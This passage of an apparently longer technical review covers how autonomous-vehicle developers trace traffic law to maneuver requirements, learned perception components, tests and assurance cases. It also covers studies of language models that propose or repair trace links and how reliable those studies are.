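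How VNVSPEC treats missing evidence matters more for safety. If a requirement should have a test but none exists, VNVSPEC records an inconclusive result, which does not stop the build. Its comparison of two versions also omits tests that went from "pass" to "inconclusive", and old results never expire. The ready-made connectors for two common machine learning libraries record a pass without checking the acceptance criteria, unless a team supplies its own check. A team that overlooked this could have a complete set of links from a statute to a pass, even though nothing had checked the acceptance criteria. Arief and colleagues have not yet tried the framework on a robot or vehicle.

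### When no line of code implements the rule

An engineer can point to the line of a conventional program that triggers the brakes, but not to the part of a neural network that recognizes a person in a wheelchair. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that developers can trace a requirement to training data, learning parameters and tests, but typically not to the parts of the model that fulfill it. They can therefore show that the model handles particular examples, but not that it handles every case.

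Training data can still have requirements of its own. For the crossing, the data might have to include people in wheelchairs, at night and partly hidden by parked cars. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a requirement for 10,000 fully annotated images. Reviewers check that this requirement traces to one for the AI system and that the number is large enough for the conditions in which the car will drive. The total alone is weak evidence of coverage, since 10,000 images could include only three wheelchairs. Developers can fill gaps with simulated scenes.

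Performance targets also need a link to the maneuver. If a detector processes 20 images a second, missing a pedestrian in one image delays detection by 0.05 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 meters. Missing the pedestrian in ten consecutive images delays detection by half a second, or 7 meters, which uses up the entire time budget for the stop. A target such as "detect pedestrians in 95% of images" allows either pattern. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) starts from hazardous vehicle behavior and derives the patterns of error in individual modules that could cause it, which gives developers a better basis for such targets.

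For some narrow properties, a proof can supplement the tests. In an example from Arief and colleagues, a network must reject blurred medical images, and engineers try to prove that it still does so after any small enough change to the pixels. A successful proof covers every such change to the images in the test set, but not other blurred images. If the proof fails, the result is inconclusive, because the method may be too coarse to prove a true property.

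### A published case for a pedestrian detector

Few companies let outsiders follow such a chain for a learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator and uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. The software and the safety case are open source.

They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe. It has six stages:

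1. Define the component's role in the system and the scope of its safety case.
2. Derive safety requirements for the component.
3. Derive data requirements and collect the data.
4. Train the model and check it on internal test data.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on the training.
6. Integrate it and test the whole system.

Each of the last five stages ends with an argument, and the whole process produces 34 pieces of documentation. An assessor can trace a test result back to the data requirement and the safety requirement it serves. Borg and colleagues chose a minimal operational design domain, but their safety case still became large. A road vehicle would need a far larger one, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that few tools automate the handling of AMLAS evidence.

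One of the project's lessons concerns the formula for choosing among trained models, which involves trade-offs, presumably including how many missed pedestrians to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. Passengers and pedestrians may want different trade-offs, and a developer can choose one in a single line of training code without realizing that stakeholders disagree about it. The formula therefore needs a trace link as much as the ranking of two traffic rules does.

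Borg and colleagues also found that simulated data particularly limited the validity of their negative examples, the images without pedestrians. A detector that ignores every object in a simulator may still mistake a statue or a poster for a person on a real street.

The case is strong evidence that engineers can document a learned component from its safety requirements to its tests, but it does not address whether those requirements are right. The method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) takes the system's safety requirements as its input. A team could therefore complete all 34 documents even if those requirements wrongly left out braking for cyclists.

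### Practice under ISO/PAS 8800

Nolte and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, also assumes developers have already analyzed the system and written its requirements. It requires traceability from those requirements to the AI components but offers no specific method.

According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the AI system and its models fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while a conventional component that prepares their input falls under ISO 26262, even if it is part of the AI system. The traceability chain for one pedestrian detector may therefore pass through documents from two teams following different standards.

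A low risk rating can also leave a learned component out of the traceability chain. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a driver assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Because the driver remains responsible, unintended activation of the feature received the lowest rating under ISO 26262, "quality management", which brings no special safety requirements.

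But perception software might wrongly classify a road as suitable and encourage the driver to let go of the wheel. When Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analyzed the same feature under ISO 21448, they identified this as a hazard that could cause severe injuries. They added a requirement to use different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is within its design domain. An engineer who traced the perception software back through the ISO 26262 documents alone would find no safety requirement and might conclude that the software was harmless. The case shows how such a gap can arise but not how dangerous it is, because the team assumed rather than calculated that the risk was too high without the added requirement.

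Developers can also monitor a learned component while the car is driving. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a framework that links safety goals to formal specifications, the monitor's verdicts during operation, and logs. At the crossing, a monitor could reject any planned path that doesn't stop when a pedestrian is near. Engineers can trace that rule to a particular piece of code. However, if the monitor and the planner get pedestrians' positions from the same detector, the monitor will miss the people the detector misses.

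### Why a stated reason is not a trace link

A driving model trained end to end turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. It may have no separate detector or prediction software, so engineers cannot assign each capability to a component. They can still link the stopping requirement to training data, tests of the whole car and a monitor. But if the car stops too late, they cannot tell from component tests whether it detected the pedestrian late or wrongly predicted what the pedestrian would do.

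Some models also state reasons for their actions, such as "stopping for a pedestrian at the crossing". These statements differ from trace links, which developers make before the car drives to record why it should stop. Someone is accountable for that decision, whereas the model produces its sentence during a drive and nobody has checked it against a source. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes a common distinction between explanations given after the fact and a model's inherent transparency. A model that can state reasons may lack that transparency.

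The stated reason may also be false. Suppose the car stopped because the vehicle ahead braked, and the model produced the sentence about a pedestrian because similar scenes in its training data were paired with similar sentences. Engineers could test this by removing the pedestrian from a simulated version of the scene. If the car still stops, the pedestrian was not necessary for the stop.

Even a true stated reason leaves out most of what a link should record. It does not show that section 26 requires the stop, or who decided that standing near a crossing counts as intending to cross. If the law changed, engineers could not use stated reasons to find everything in the model that depends on section 26. Stated reasons are more useful as test evidence, because developers could compare them with the reasons in the specification and investigate any drive in which the car performed the right maneuver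 but gave the wrong reason.

### How much of the difficulty comes from AI

Nolte and colleagues argue that people blame AI for problems that come mainly from the open world, which developers cannot fully foresee whether they write the software by hand or train it. In their parked-cars example, the specification already lacked the hidden area before anyone chose an implementation.

They contrast their view with a slide by Phil Koopman stating that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The Vee is a common model of development in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then up through tests, with each level of testing matched to a level of design. In a learned component, training replaces much of the detailed design at the bottom, so reviewers have less to check before testing begins. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* gives some support for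 treating AI as a special problem, concluding that existing standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks, although it considers ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive.

The road incidents support Nolte and colleagues' view of the upper part of the chain. Tesla's rolling stops and Uber's omission of pedestrians outside crosswalks would have been wrong in any kind of software. Waymo would have needed to rank its two school bus requirements no matter how it built its cars.

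The argument is weaker for learned planners, as their own example shows. An engineer can read the code that makes a handwritten planner slow the car beside a hidden area. If the planner is learned, the engineer knows that the training data contained labeled hidden areas, but only testing can show whether the car slows down because of them. Nolte and colleagues accept that the black-box character of such models is a specific difficulty, and that nobody has yet fully connected behavior specifications to the needs of AI development. Using AI therefore seems to have little effect on finding the right requirement but a large effect on showing that the car meets it. The effect is greatest for end-to-end models, because engineers have fewer intermediate results to check.

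### Tests generated from traffic law

Learned components depend heavily on tests, so the tests need a clear source too. STADA, by Saha and colleagues, generates tests from temporal-logic formulas of Virginia's traffic laws. The first part of a formula describes when a rule applies, for example when another vehicle has reached a stop-sign intersection before the car and is still there. The second part describes what the car must then do.

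STADA works out the different ways the first part can come true and represents each as a graph of objects and their relations. It places vehicles in a simulator to match the graph and plans routes that should produce the situation. During the run, the other vehicles speed up or slow down to stay near the car, because most traffic rules apply only when vehicles are close together.

Saha and colleagues tested STADA with eight formulas and a loosened version of one of them, using two learned driving systems, TransFuser++ and InterFuser. The formulas allowed 15 physically possible situations. STADA used 80 simulations for the original eight formulas, and the other methods were allowed the same number.

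| Method | Situations reached with TransFuser++ | With InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| STADA | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Vehicles placed at random | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Ten times as many vehicles placed at random | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| ScenicNL, in which a language model writes the scenes | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

STADA passed the best alternative's final score after 10 to 12 simulations. Its advantage over random placement is convincing, because random placement rarely produced the right situation even with ten times as many vehicles. The comparison with ScenicNL is much weaker, because it used a 2023 version of GPT-4 with one attempt per formula, and only three of the eight resulting programs compiled. The researchers counted the 44 missing simulations as empty, so the result is weak evidence of what current language models could do.

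Two rules about following other vehicles too closely account for 8 of the 15 situations. STADA reached at least one situation for seven of the nine formulas, compared with four for the best alternative. No method produced an overtaking maneuver in the opposite lane, because the driving systems did not attempt one.

These scores measure only whether a situation arose, so a car that ignored every stop sign could score as well as a careful one. Developers can use the second part of the same formula to check whether the car obeyed the law, so each test is linked to the rule it checks. But STADA varies only what the formula mentions. A formula about school buses that left out remote assistance would not lead STADA to generate a test in which a remote assistant gives the wrong answer, as one did in Austin in January 2026.

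## Using language models to create and repair links

A team with 200 legal provisions and 500 requirements has 100,000 pairs that might need a link. At ten seconds a pair, one person would need about 280 hours to check them all, and most questions of traffic law take longer than ten seconds to settle. The links also need rechecking whenever a legislature amends a statute or an engineer rewords a requirement, because the old link stays in the database whether or not it still holds.

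*TraceLLM* (2026) distinguishes between creating links, maintaining them as documents change, and checking that they are correct. Language models are attractive for all three tasks because they can compare texts that share few words, such as a statute about foreseeable intentions and a requirement about a pedestrian's distance from the kerb. Schlathölter, whose ReqToCode tool uses a compiler to protect links between requirements and code, objects that recovering lost links accepts their decay as inevitable. But a compiler cannot interpret a statute, and it can protect links only after someone has made them.

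### Counting false and missing links

Recall is the share of the true links that a tool finds. Precision is the share of its proposed links that are true. Suppose 600 of the 100,000 pairs are true links. A tool with 80% recall finds 480 of them and misses 120. The reviewer's work then depends on the precision:

| Precision | Links proposed | False links to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 533 | 53 |
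| 50% | 960 | 480 |
| 30% | 1,600 | 1,120 |
| 10% | 4,800 | 4,320 |

At two minutes per proposal, the review takes about 18 hours at 90% precision and 53 hours at 30%. High precision is hard to reach because true links are rare. A tool that wrongly accepts only 1% of the 99,400 unrelated pairs produces 994 false links. Researchers often accept low precision to get higher recall, because a reviewer can reject false links but won't see the links the tool missed.

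### Finding the law behind a requirement

*Classifier or Prompt* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to link software requirements to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The prompt described 26 provisions, gave five worked examples with reasons, and told the model to favor recall over precision. The test covered 290 requirements from four projects, including a password manager. Two requirements engineers had identified 251 true links by hand.

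GPT-4o found 211 of these links and also proposed 497 false ones. The researchers compared this result with those from simpler prompts used in earlier work, also run on GPT-4o, and from Kashif, their own classifier, which links texts it scores as similar in meaning. The last row of the table is a point of comparison calculated from their data.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the new prompt | 84% | 29% |
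| GPT-4o with the best earlier prompt | 56% | 9% |
| Kashif | 15% | 10% |
| Linking every requirement to the right of access | 41% | 37% |

The baseline does well because 114 of the 281 links in the full documents lead to that one provision. On the study's combined score, which gives recall more weight, the baseline would reach about 40%, compared with 27% for the best earlier prompt and 61% for the new one. The new prompt is a real improvement, but the earlier prompts were a weak comparison. Ten of the 26 provisions had no true links, so the test cannot show whether GPT-4o would find links to them.

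After training on links to US health privacy rules, Kashif found 67% of the links in new healthcare documents, at 49% precision. Its recall fell to 15% on the GDPR, so such tools may perform much worse on a law they weren't trained on. Any model's score on data protection law is similarly weak evidence of how well it would do on traffic law.

Some of GPT-4o's false links came from the prompt, which required it to choose at least one provision for every requirement. In the password manager's document, at least 32 of the 73 requirements had no correct link. Other false links were to provisions that looked relevant but weren't. For example, one requirement was that the password database must not open without its key file. GPT-4o linked it to the GDPR's right of access, explaining that a user needs the file to gain access to the database. But that right lets people see the data that an organization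 holds about them, and has little to do with unlocking a file.

Etezadi and colleagues counted this link as false but suggest that such links may still inform an analyst. They could do harm in a safety argument, however. If a tool confused the German rules for passing an obstacle with those for overtaking, the car could wrongly be allowed or forbidden to cross a solid center line.

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Etezadi and colleagues left other models to future work, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of their test on a newer model. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) evaluates recent frontier models on a different kind of trace link, between the Rust programming language's project goals and chat discussions about them. People checked the links that the models proposed, which measures precision well but doesn't count the links the models missed.

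### From a clause to a requirement

A tool can also write the requirement from the law, so that the link exists from the start. Nair and Anish (2026), in *From Regulation to Requirements*, used GPT-5 to do this for the whole GDPR and the EU's AI Act, 972 clauses in all. The model first classified each clause by whether it implied anything that software must do, then wrote requirements, each with a plain-language explanation, for the clauses it had kept.

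Judged against the labels of six requirements engineers, GPT-5 wrongly kept 61 clauses of the GDPR and 113 of the AI Act. The reported accuracy implies that it missed only about six clauses in the GDPR and none in the AI Act. That is impressive, but the engineers had no legal training, and usually only one of them judged each clause. If the engineer and the model both overlooked an obligation, the omission would count as correct. Nair and Anish also point out that missed clauses go unnoticed because the second step never receives them.

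The engineers then rated the 1,091 requirements on a scale from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 4.60 for the GDPR and 4.45 for the AI Act, but correctness averaged only 3.74 and 3.54. The weakest results tended to come from clauses with exceptions or conditions, and from clauses that grant people rights. One requirement, to "respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4", did not state any of those conditions and received a 1.

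An exception to a rule is often in another provision, so a model has to follow cross-references to find it. GPT-5 missed 36 of the GDPR's 232 cross-references and 44 of the AI Act's 350. A tool that reads only legislation would also miss the German permission to cross a solid line, because that permission comes from court decisions.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, apply the idea to Chinese traffic law. They give a language model an organized catalog of traffic situations to help it work out which laws apply in each. On 5,897 scenarios, this matched laws to scenarios 29.1% better than other methods, and improved the accuracy of the resulting obligations and prohibitions by 36.9% and 38.2%. They also used the results to monitor a car during field tests. These relative gains don't show how many matches are still wrong, which a developer needs to know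 when deciding how much to review.

### Turning traffic rules into formulas

Translating a rule into temporal logic normally takes someone who understands both the law and the logic. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) introduced a prompt that has a language model translate the rule in steps. The model breaks the rule into parts, names a predicate for each part, and joins the predicates with a limited set of logical operators. They intended the method as an assistant whose output a person would select or edit.

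The prompt contains two worked examples for the model to imitate. One is the rule that a car about to overtake should use its turn signal beforehand for t seconds:

```
G( overtake(car, other) → P[0, t] turn_signal(car) )
```

G again means "at every moment", but P here means "at some moment in the last t seconds". A single flash would therefore satisfy the formula, although the rule requires t seconds of signaling. Even this example, which is meant to teach the model, is weaker than its rule, so a reviewer cannot safely approve such formulas at a glance.

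Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions. They prompted the model to identify who must do what and under which conditions, describe the traffic scene, and then write the rule in the logic programming language Prolog. People judged 15 of the 20 translations correct. GPT-4.1 translated fewer rules correctly when given 19 worked examples instead of these steps, with 12 correct from ordinary English and 11 from a more regular form of English.

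A lead of three rules out of 20 could easily be luck, and on two rules the new prompt failed where a simpler one had succeeded. All three approaches failed on the rule that a driver must not start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. Zin and colleagues also found that the model did not reliably rank conflicting rules. It turned the rule about waiting for a green light into a fixed prohibition, because Prolog has no built-in way to express time. For vague terms, it tended to write predicates such as `safe_distance` without defining what distance is safe.

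An assumption hidden in the formula is worse than an undefined predicate, which at least shows that someone still has a decision to make. The four stages help here because the model has to list its assumptions, and a reviewer could not catch a wrong one without that list. For the rule against overtaking in the oncoming lane, the model listed the assumption that a road with a solid white line has a lane in each direction, with the line between them. This is harmless in that rule but wrong in general, and several of the 20 rules concern solid lines at the edge of the road or between lanes going the same way.

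### Checking a translation automatically

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns that language models add assumptions that are not in the legal texts they translate. It proposes a check and tests it on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code. A model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. If the two formulas are not equivalent, the method tries to find and repair the faulty step.

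Agreement between the formulas is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second formula can repeat an omission in the first. Suppose the rule is the Texas duty to stop for a school bus and remain stopped, and the first formula includes only the duty to stop. The English version and the second formula then also omit the duty to remain stopped, and the two formulas match. Someone still has to compare the English version with the statute.

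Another approach is to have several models formalize the same law and check whether the formalizations give the same outcomes for the same cases. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares formalizations of EU provisions in this way, using nine models that include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If formalizations of a traffic rule gave different outcomes for a case, the rule would probably contain a word that a lawyer needs to interpret. Agreement would be less informative, since models trained on similar texts may misread the rule in the same way.

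### Turning traffic rules into tests

*AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) generates tests that compare two versions of a scene. A tool edits a driving video, for example by adding a red light, and checks whether the driving software responds as a traffic rule requires. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B each turned rules from German and Californian rulebooks into expected responses, and GPT-4o helped choose the best of their versions.

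Three testing experts agreed or strongly agreed that the results matched the rules in 93% of their ratings for Germany and 94% for California. They objected to results that left out necessary conditions. For example, a rule against exceeding the posted limit became a test in which the car must slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, even if it is already driving at 40. A green light was taken to mean that the car should keep its current speed, even if it was stopped. Liang and colleagues deal with this by choosing only scenes in which the expected response makes sense.

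A larger problem, which attracted less attention, is that the tool's tests can require only four responses: slow down, turn left, turn right, or keep the current speed and direction. They cannot require a car to stop, so the rule to stop at a red light became a test that a car passes by slowing down. In another test, the tool adds a school bus with its hazard lights on, and the car again passes by slowing down. The Waymo car that slowed for a school bus in September 2025 and then drove on would have passed this test.

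The tests were still useful for finding faults. The tool made 46 kinds of changes to the scenes, compared with nine in a human-written set, and it exposed more violations in all six driving models tested. Fewer than half of the edited videos were valid, mostly because the image editing failed. When 15 drivers reviewed a sample, their judgments matched the tool's verdicts in about 66% of cases. In one disagreement, the tool accepted the car's slowing for an added red light, but the drivers expected the car to stop.

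Newer work on law-based tests still depends on someone's reading of the law. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) uses one language model to describe how a driver could break a rule and another to extract the features of that situation. The researchers score the second model against a reading of each law that two of them agreed on, so a high score would mean that the model's output matches their reading.

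### Models and code that carry their links

A language model that writes the design, code or tests can record the links as it goes, but it does not do so by default. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), a survey, found that fully generative systems based on language models produce no links between requirements and tests.

In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) create the links while the system is being modeled. An engineer writes the requirements by hand, following conventions such as one idea per requirement. Groups of language model agents then produce a list of concepts, a modeling language, a model of the system and a model of its behavior. In each group, one agent drafts, another checks, and a third records which requirement led to which element. Each link includes the element's location and version. When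 a requirement changes, a program can list everything in the later models that may also need to change, which is most of the work of repairing links.

Wei and colleagues tested three frontier models, one of them open-weight, in a case study of an autonomous underwater vehicle belonging to Britain's National Oceanography Centre. With all three models, the output was valid in form more often when the work was split among several agents than when a single agent did it, but whether the split also improved the output's meaning depended on the model. In a study with six participants, the method cut development time by a factor of 10 to 15.

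A separate program also checked the generated behavior model and showed that it could neither get stuck nor loop forever without responding. These guarantees are useful, but they do not show that the vehicle does what it is supposed to do. A model of a car that never gave way to pedestrians could pass both checks. The links also start at the handwritten requirements, so they cannot reveal whether those requirements misread the law.

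In *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, Panda (2026) had language models cite a numbered requirement beside every significant line of code. A program then reported any citation whose number did not appear in the specification. Panda ran 20 programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with GLM-5-turbo, then planted unrequested lines, such as extra functions. All the planted lines passed the ordinary tests, but the citation check caught 86% of them in Claude's code and 88% in GLM's, with no false alarms. Three workflows that put no citations in the code caught none.

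Every planted line cited a made-up number, so the experiment shows only that a program can find numbers missing from a list. A language model that adds an unrequested function seems more likely to cite a real requirement that sounds related, as GPT-4o did with the right of access, and the check would accept that citation. Invented citations are therefore the easiest error to catch, but a person still has to check whether a real citation is attached to the right line.

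Requiring citations also made the code less repeatable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between separate runs fell from 0.75 to 0.54 for Claude and from 0.64 to 0.51 for GLM. Panda suggests this is because the models place their citations differently each time, but the measure removes comments before comparing the code, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, a team that regenerates its code after a change may have to re-review more lines.

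### Who approves the links

About 70% of the links GPT-4o proposed were wrong, so a person should review and approve them before they go into a safety case. Review is feasible even at that error rate, because the model proposed only two or three provisions for each requirement, while an analyst working alone would have to consider all 26. A manufacturer that has to defend its reading of a law in court also needs a person who made that decision and is responsible for it.

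Practitioners also seem to want human review. For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 people about tools for checking requirements against the AI Act. Participants thought language models were promising for mapping obligations to requirements and organizing evidence, but had strong concerns about full automation. The study was small and collected opinions, so it cannot show that human review works.

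The opposite worry is that reviewers will approve whatever reads well. Etezadi and colleagues did not test analysts using their tool, so nobody knows how many of the 497 false links an analyst would have accepted. Evidence from other studies is indirect but not reassuring. The engineers in Nair and Anish's study rated all 1,091 explanations plausible, including those for requirements they had marked as poor. They had to judge only whether an explanation was reasonable and fitted the requirement, and an explanation can meet both criteria even when the requirement is wrong. In a separate survey of 25 practitioners, the explanations significantly raised confidence in acting on the requirements, which is a benefit only when the requirements are right.

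The expert review of Liang and colleagues' tests is more telling. The vocabulary of the tests had no way to require a stop, even at a red light, yet the only Californian rating below neutral went to the green-light rule. The experts may have considered slowing down close enough for this type of test. Even so, they knew the subject and were reading one rule at a time, and they raised almost no objections to the lack of a term for stopping, the most important response.

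More accurate models could make this worse. A reviewer who rejects two out of three links has to stay alert, but one who rejects one in 50 may stop reading the statutes. Companies could have reviewers read the provision and the requirement before seeing the model's explanation, and write the reason for the link themselves. This would use up some of the time the tool saves, so it makes most sense for links that permit a maneuver or depend on an exception. It also wouldn't help find missing links, because reviewers can approve only the links the model proposes.

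## Measuring, auditing and updating the links

An assessor from an approval authority sees a finished set of links without having attended the meetings where people approved them. Counting gives such an outsider a quick first check, and a program can calculate four simple measures:

- the share of needs with at least one requirement
- the share of maneuver requirements with at least one source
- the share of links with a recorded assumption
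- the share of links that nobody has reviewed since either end changed

### Counting links in a small table

This invented table covers part of the specification for a driverless van:

| Need | Maneuver requirement | Recorded assumption | Either end last changed | Last review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians can use marked crossings | Stop before the crossing when a pedestrian is near it | A pedestrian near the crossing intends to use it | March | May |
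| Oncoming drivers keep priority at an obstacle | Wait behind the obstacle until they have passed | None | January | February |
| Passengers can get off safely | Stop beside the kerb to let them out | They use the door on the kerb side | June | April |
| Ambulances can get through | Pull over when a siren approaches | None | February | March |
| People can cross safely away from marked crossings | None | | | |
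| None | Edge forward after waiting ten seconds at a junction | | | |

Four of the five needs (80%) have a requirement, and four of the five requirements (80%) have a source. Two of the four links (50%) have a recorded assumption, and one (25%) has not been reviewed since a change in June. The developers still need to address the gaps. The van has no requirement to protect people who cross away from marked crossings, and the developers have recorded no reason for it to edge forward at junctions.

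Suppose the team needs perfect scores by Friday. Someone links the need to cross away from marked crossings to the first requirement, which mentions pedestrians, and links edging forward to the need to let ambulances through. They write "normal conditions" in the empty assumption fields and confirm the outdated link without reading it. The first three measures rise to 100% and the last falls to zero, but the van drives as before. Deleting the uncovered need would also have raised the first score, so a team can also score higher by collecting fewer needs.

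Guo and colleagues describe a score that combines validity (whether links follow the project's rules on what may link to what), completeness (the share of items with at least one link) and correctness. A program can calculate the first two, but people have to judge correctness. *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (2026), which measures links between design documents, reports the number of links next to the percentage, because a project with two valid links scores the same 100% as one with fifty. It gives no figure for missing links, because different teams can legitimately design different systems from the same brief and nobody knows how many links are necessary. For traffic law, a catalog such as China's 398 compliance criteria could provide a total to compare against, but no such list exists for people's other needs from a vehicle.

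*TVR* (Niu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports wrong and missing links in a real car project. Engineers had linked 1,320 stakeholder requirements to 48 system requirements, all concerning the fault codes a car stores when a message between its computers is missing or implausible. Every stakeholder requirement apparently had a link, so the first measure would have been 100%. Two of the researchers checked all 2,132 links against the company's guidelines and judged 219, about 10%, invalid. A language model also proposed links the engineers had not made, and the researchers judged 85.5% of its proposals correct. That implies more than 400 missing links, close to a fifth of all valid links.

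This was one project with short, formulaic requirements. Linking a statute to a maneuver takes more interpretation, so the error rate there could well be higher.

If one link in ten is wrong, a random sample of 30 will contain at least one wrong link about 96% of the time, so an auditor can notice a problem of this size without checking every link. But a sample that small would almost certainly miss a single wrong link among 2,000. It therefore makes sense to check every link that supports a permission to proceed, such as edging forward at a junction, and to sample the rest.

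### One branch of an assurance case

Many developers draw an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. VNVSPEC, the framework by Arief and colleagues, can export such a tree, but people still have to argue that a requirement is a fair reading of the law.

One branch for the van could run as follows, with invented test figures:

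1. **Claim:** Within its operational design domain, the van gives way to pedestrians at marked crossings.
2. **Interpretation:** Section 26 of the German traffic code requires the van to stop if a pedestrian near the crossing intends to use it. A dated legal opinion supports this reading.
3. **Assumption:** Anyone who could reach the crossing before the van stops is within 7 meters of it. Recordings of pedestrians support this distance.
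4. **Requirement:** The van stops before the crossing when a pedestrian is within 7 meters of it.
5. **Components:** The detector, prediction software, planner and brakes together respond within half a second.
6. **Evidence:** The van stopped correctly in all 3,000 simulated approaches.

Trace links connect each step to the next, and each step to the exact version of the document that supports it. The simulations support only the lower part of the branch, so the legal opinion and the recordings have to support the rest.

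The 7 meters is roughly how far a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s travels while the van stops. The van needs about 5.1 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, assuming half a second of delay and braking at 3 m/s².

### What an auditor asks

| Joint | Questions |
|---|---|
| Claim to interpretation | Who read section 26, in which version, and which court decisions did they consult? Does the claim cover everyone the section protects, including people in wheelchairs? |
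| Interpretation to assumption | What did the developers have to assume? Which observation would prove them wrong, and who is looking for it? |
| Assumption to requirement | Does the requirement hold in every situation the assumption covers? Does another requirement outrank it? |
| Requirement to components | Do the time limits add up? Which parts share a detector and could therefore fail together? |
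| Components to evidence | Did the tests use the current software? Does the pass criterion match the requirement? How many failures could the tests have missed? |
| Evidence back to the claim | Do the tests resemble the crossings where the van operates? What have vans on the road done since? |

The auditor might ask whether 7 meters is enough for a running child. At 3 m/s, a child covers about 15 meters while the van is stopping, so a child who starts running 12 meters away could reach the crossing before the van stops. The van could still pass all 3,000 simulations, because whoever wrote them used the same 7 meters to decide when the van had to stop.

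The number of tests matters too. Even if the simulations closely resemble real approaches, 3,000 simulated tests without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the van fails less than about once in 1,000 approaches. At that rate, 1,000 vans that each meet 20 pedestrians a day at crossings would together fail about 20 times a day. The auditor cannot judge whether the evidence is sufficient unless the claim includes an acceptable failure rate.

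NASA's software engineering handbook recommends links in both directions, so an auditor could also ride in the van, note something it does, such as edging forward at a junction, and ask an engineer to find the reason in the records. If the engineer has to ask a former colleague instead, the coverage figures mean little.

### What reviews of real projects found

Safety guidelines prescribe traceability for two reasons, according to a study summary published by Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science research meetings. Traceability is an indirect sign of good practice, and it directly shows that developers have explored particular hazards and dealt with them. The researchers compared projects with guidelines for cars, aircraft, medical devices and spacecraft. They found that all the projects had made some attempt to comply, but that there was a significant gap between what the guidelines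 prescribe and what manufacturers deliver. These findings are not recent, since one of the guidelines was the predecessor of today's aviation software standard.

In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration. They found nine widespread problems with the traceability information, which made it harder for reviewers to evaluate the products' safety promptly. The sample is small, but the problems occurred even though the manufacturers knew that a regulator would read their records.

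*Software Traceability in the Automotive Domain* (Maro, Steghöfer and Staron, 2018) describes how such gaps arise at an automotive supplier. The company used eight development tools, and engineers linked items in different tools by copying identifiers by hand. Nobody was responsible for checking whether people followed the process for creating links, although review meetings sometimes exposed mistakes. The company faced 17 of 22 traceability challenges drawn from the literature, and six of those remained unsolved, including how to assess the links themselves.

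Reconstructing links later may not work. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes how an investigation of a quality problem at a company failed because the links between development documents were missing. The investigators tried to rebuild them from the existing material, but this took a lot of time and was impossible in most cases.

These studies measured different things, so their results can't be combined into an overall error rate. None examined links from traffic law to maneuvers. Still, they give little reason to trust a set of links just because a standard required it.

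### An amended traffic law

If Germany amended section 26 to give cyclists riding across a marked crossing the same priority as pedestrians, someone at the company would first have to notice. In VNVSPEC, each reference to a standard names its edition, so a new edition cannot silently change what the reference means, but Arief and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to find out about new ones. A team could give each source an owner who checks it regularly and records when a new version takes effect.

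The owner then marks the links to section 26 as suspect, meaning that one end has changed since the last review, though the link may still be correct. According to Arief and colleagues, the open-source tools Doorstop and OpenFastTrace can detect suspect or outdated links, but VNVSPEC cannot.

The marking is more useful when the links are precise. Wei and colleagues point out that links between different kinds of engineering models often lead only to a whole model, so someone has to find the affected element by hand. Links to laws can have the same weakness. If they cite the whole traffic code, one amendment could make hundreds of links suspect, and reviewers may start dismissing the warnings. If each link cites a specific section instead, an amendment to section 26 would flag only the links to that section, perhaps a dozen.

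Next, a program follows the suspect links and lists everything that depends on them. For the van, the list includes the stopping requirement, the detector and its training data, the prediction software, the tests and the claim in the assurance case. This impact analysis finds only what people have linked, so it would miss a road map that records priority at crossings but isn't linked to the law.

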